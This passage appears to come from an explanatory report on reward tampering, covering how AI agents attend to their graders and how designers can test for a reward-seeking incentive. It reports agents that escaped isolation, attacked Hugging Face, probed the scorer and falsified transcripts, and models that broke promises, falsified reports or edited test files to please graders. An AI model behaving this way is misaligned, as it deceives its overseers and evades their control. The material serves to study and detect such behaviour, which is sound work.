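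- For Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs of awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even though the prompt didn't mention grading and the model didn't write about it.

Only some of this is reward tampering. A model that reads a grading script hasn't changed how it is scored, and a model may reason about its grader without acting on that reasoning. But these cases show models paying attention to the scoring process as well as the task, which deliberate tampering would require.

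During a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents communicated with one another, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. They also looked for ways to alter the records of their work, because they wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had got their results.

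The incident shows why designers should include the arrow from an agent's actions to its grader even if the grader is supposed to be out of reach. A separate diagram for each agent would also have been misleading, because some agents risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to get information for the group. An agent optimizing only for its own score would have had little reason to do this.

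In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), Cotra calls focusing only on securing test environments a "losing battle", because agents with the same motives will be much more capable in six months. That is a reason to change agents' motives, as path-specific objectives are meant to do. But the incident didn't test path-specific training, and the investigation didn't compare it with other kinds of training. The incident is also weak evidence about whether isolation prevents accidents, since these agents were actively looking for a way around it.

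### Testing the incentive directly

Designers can test a trained agent by changing the delicate state, or the agent's reasons for changing that state, and comparing how the agent behaves. The table shows the results they should expect.

| What the designers do | Path-specific agent | Agent that seeks reward through *Z* |
|---|---|---|
| Change *Z* themselves | Adapts if its baseline follows the new value, and otherwise acts as before | Adapts |
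| Raise the reward for changing *Z* | Changes *Z* no more often | Changes *Z* more often |
| Guarantee that *Z* will change anyway | Makes no effort to change *Z*, as before | Stops making an effort to change *Z* |

Changing *Z* can show that an agent has the wrong baseline, but it can't rule out an incentive to manipulate *Z*. In the ice-cream example, a standard agent and a path-specific agent that updates its baseline both take the short path once the person is in the river.

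Suppose designers run 1,000 trials in which changing the reward code would raise the recorded reward and 1,000 in which it would not affect it, and they make sure the agent knows which kind of trial it is in. If the agent changes the code in 60 trials of the first kind and 57 of the second, the changes look like accidents, though sampling error could hide a real increase of about 2 percentage points. If it changes the code in 400 trials of the first kind and 57 of the second, it is probably doing so to get the reward.

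**Guaranteeing the change.** This test follows from a definition of intention that Carey discusses. Suppose an agent chooses one policy over another that earns less. The agent intends to influence *Z* if the other policy would have done at least as well with *Z* set to the value it takes under the chosen policy. If several variables must be set together, the definition uses the smallest sufficient set. In the diamond example, rewriting the code earns 10 points and delivering earns 1. Delivering would also have earned 10 if the code had already been rewritten, so by this definition the agent intends to change the code. If someone else were certain to rewrite the code, and rewriting it took the agent a little effort, the agent should stop doing it.

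A control incentive depends on how the world works, but intention in this sense depends on the agent's beliefs, so the designers have to convince the agent that the code will change. Carey notes that the earlier paper *The Reasons that Agents Act* introduced a behavioural version of control incentives and applied it to language models.

The result of a test can also depend on when in training it is run. Carey gives the example of a lock whose combination is 9, 9, where the agent chooses one digit and then the other. If the agent always starts with 8, the lock stays shut whatever it chooses next, so it has no incentive to control the second digit until it learns to start with 9. Similarly, an agent that hasn't learned how to reach the reward code may show no incentive to change it, so designers would have to repeat their tests as training continues.

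### Testing what a model believes its grader wants

With a language model, the easiest way to change its beliefs about the grader is to put new information in the prompt. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) uses an opening message in which someone called John claims to grade the model's training. John says that he gives low scores to cautious or partial answers, and asks the model to keep the conversation secret. Other versions of the message help show what the model is responding to:

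- One makes the same claims in different words.
- One changes the grader's name to Maria.
- One keeps John's original message but adds that he is off duty and isn't scoring the conversation.

If a model behaves badly only when John is scoring, it is probably responding to the prospect of reward. If it behaves just as badly when he is off duty, it may have learned to respond to the wording or the situation instead. The paraphrase helps distinguish these explanations.

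A capable model may recognise such a prompt as a test. Højmark and colleagues give an example in which GPT-5.5 noticed a conflict between what the grader and the user wanted, decided it was a test, and wrote the code in the user's preferred style. Their own method therefore changes the model's beliefs through further training:

1. They write thousands of documents, such as news articles and internal memos, that describe a world where the grader prefers one behaviour and another authority prefers the opposite.
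2. They write a second set in which the preferences are the other way round.
3. They train one copy of the model on each set. The documents describe what people and graders want but never show an AI model acting on it.
4. They give both copies the same tasks and compare their behaviour.

The method needs two conflicting authorities because a model might assume that the grader and the user want the same thing. If the documents mentioned only the grader's preference, a model that followed it might just be trying to please the user.

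Let *f* be a behaviour, *G* the grader and *D* the other authority. If *p* is how often the model does *f* when *G* prefers it and *D* prefers the opposite, and *p′* is how often it does *f* when the preferences are reversed, the simplest measure is *p* − *p′*. A positive result means that the model sides with the grader. For most comparisons, Højmark and colleagues instead use

$$\Delta_f = \log\frac{p}{1-p} - \log\frac{p'}{1-p'},$$

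because a rate that is already close to 0 or 100% has little room to move.

They applied the method to checkpoints from a capabilities-focused o3 training run with no safety training. In one task, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but then needs that tool to finish. In the documents, either the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, or the reverse. The table shows how often each checkpoint broke its promise, with Δ calculated from the rounded rates.

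| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points | 0.7 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted. A task that gave the model an incentive to falsify reports had a similar result. Højmark and colleagues also tested harmless choices of coding style at four points in the run, averaging results across 14 evaluations. The model increasingly chose the grader's preferred style over the one favored by users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. The model's preferences changed much less when the conflict didn't involve the grader.

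To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right authority in most cases. However, on three of the four evaluations, the version trained to please users appeared to favour the grader slightly over users. The original model already tended to favour the grader, and they think this version had not learned its new goal very well.

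Højmark and colleagues ran a more independent check on the two models that had learned to edit test files. They measured how far the grader's preference changed the way each model built lists in short Python tasks. The average difference rose from 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the version that edited tests, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The documents didn't mention editing tests, so these models seem to have learned a broader habit of pleasing the grader.

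The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from a single run, and most of the tasks were short coding problems. The extra training may also change more in a model than the intended belief. A small difference is hard to interpret, because the model may not have learned the content of the documents or may not recall it during the task. More capable models might even detect the change to their beliefs.

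A large difference doesn't show that a model would change its grader, because a TI-ignoring agent also does what its current reward function rewards but has no incentive to alter that function. To find out whether a model would tamper, designers would still need to give it an opportunity and vary how much it would gain.

They would also need a record of what happened that the model can't change. In the July 2026 incident, Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, though only on a small scale. There was so much material that the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. According to Axios, one of those agents had taken part in the attack. The investigators don't believe that it deceived them, but they can't confirm this.
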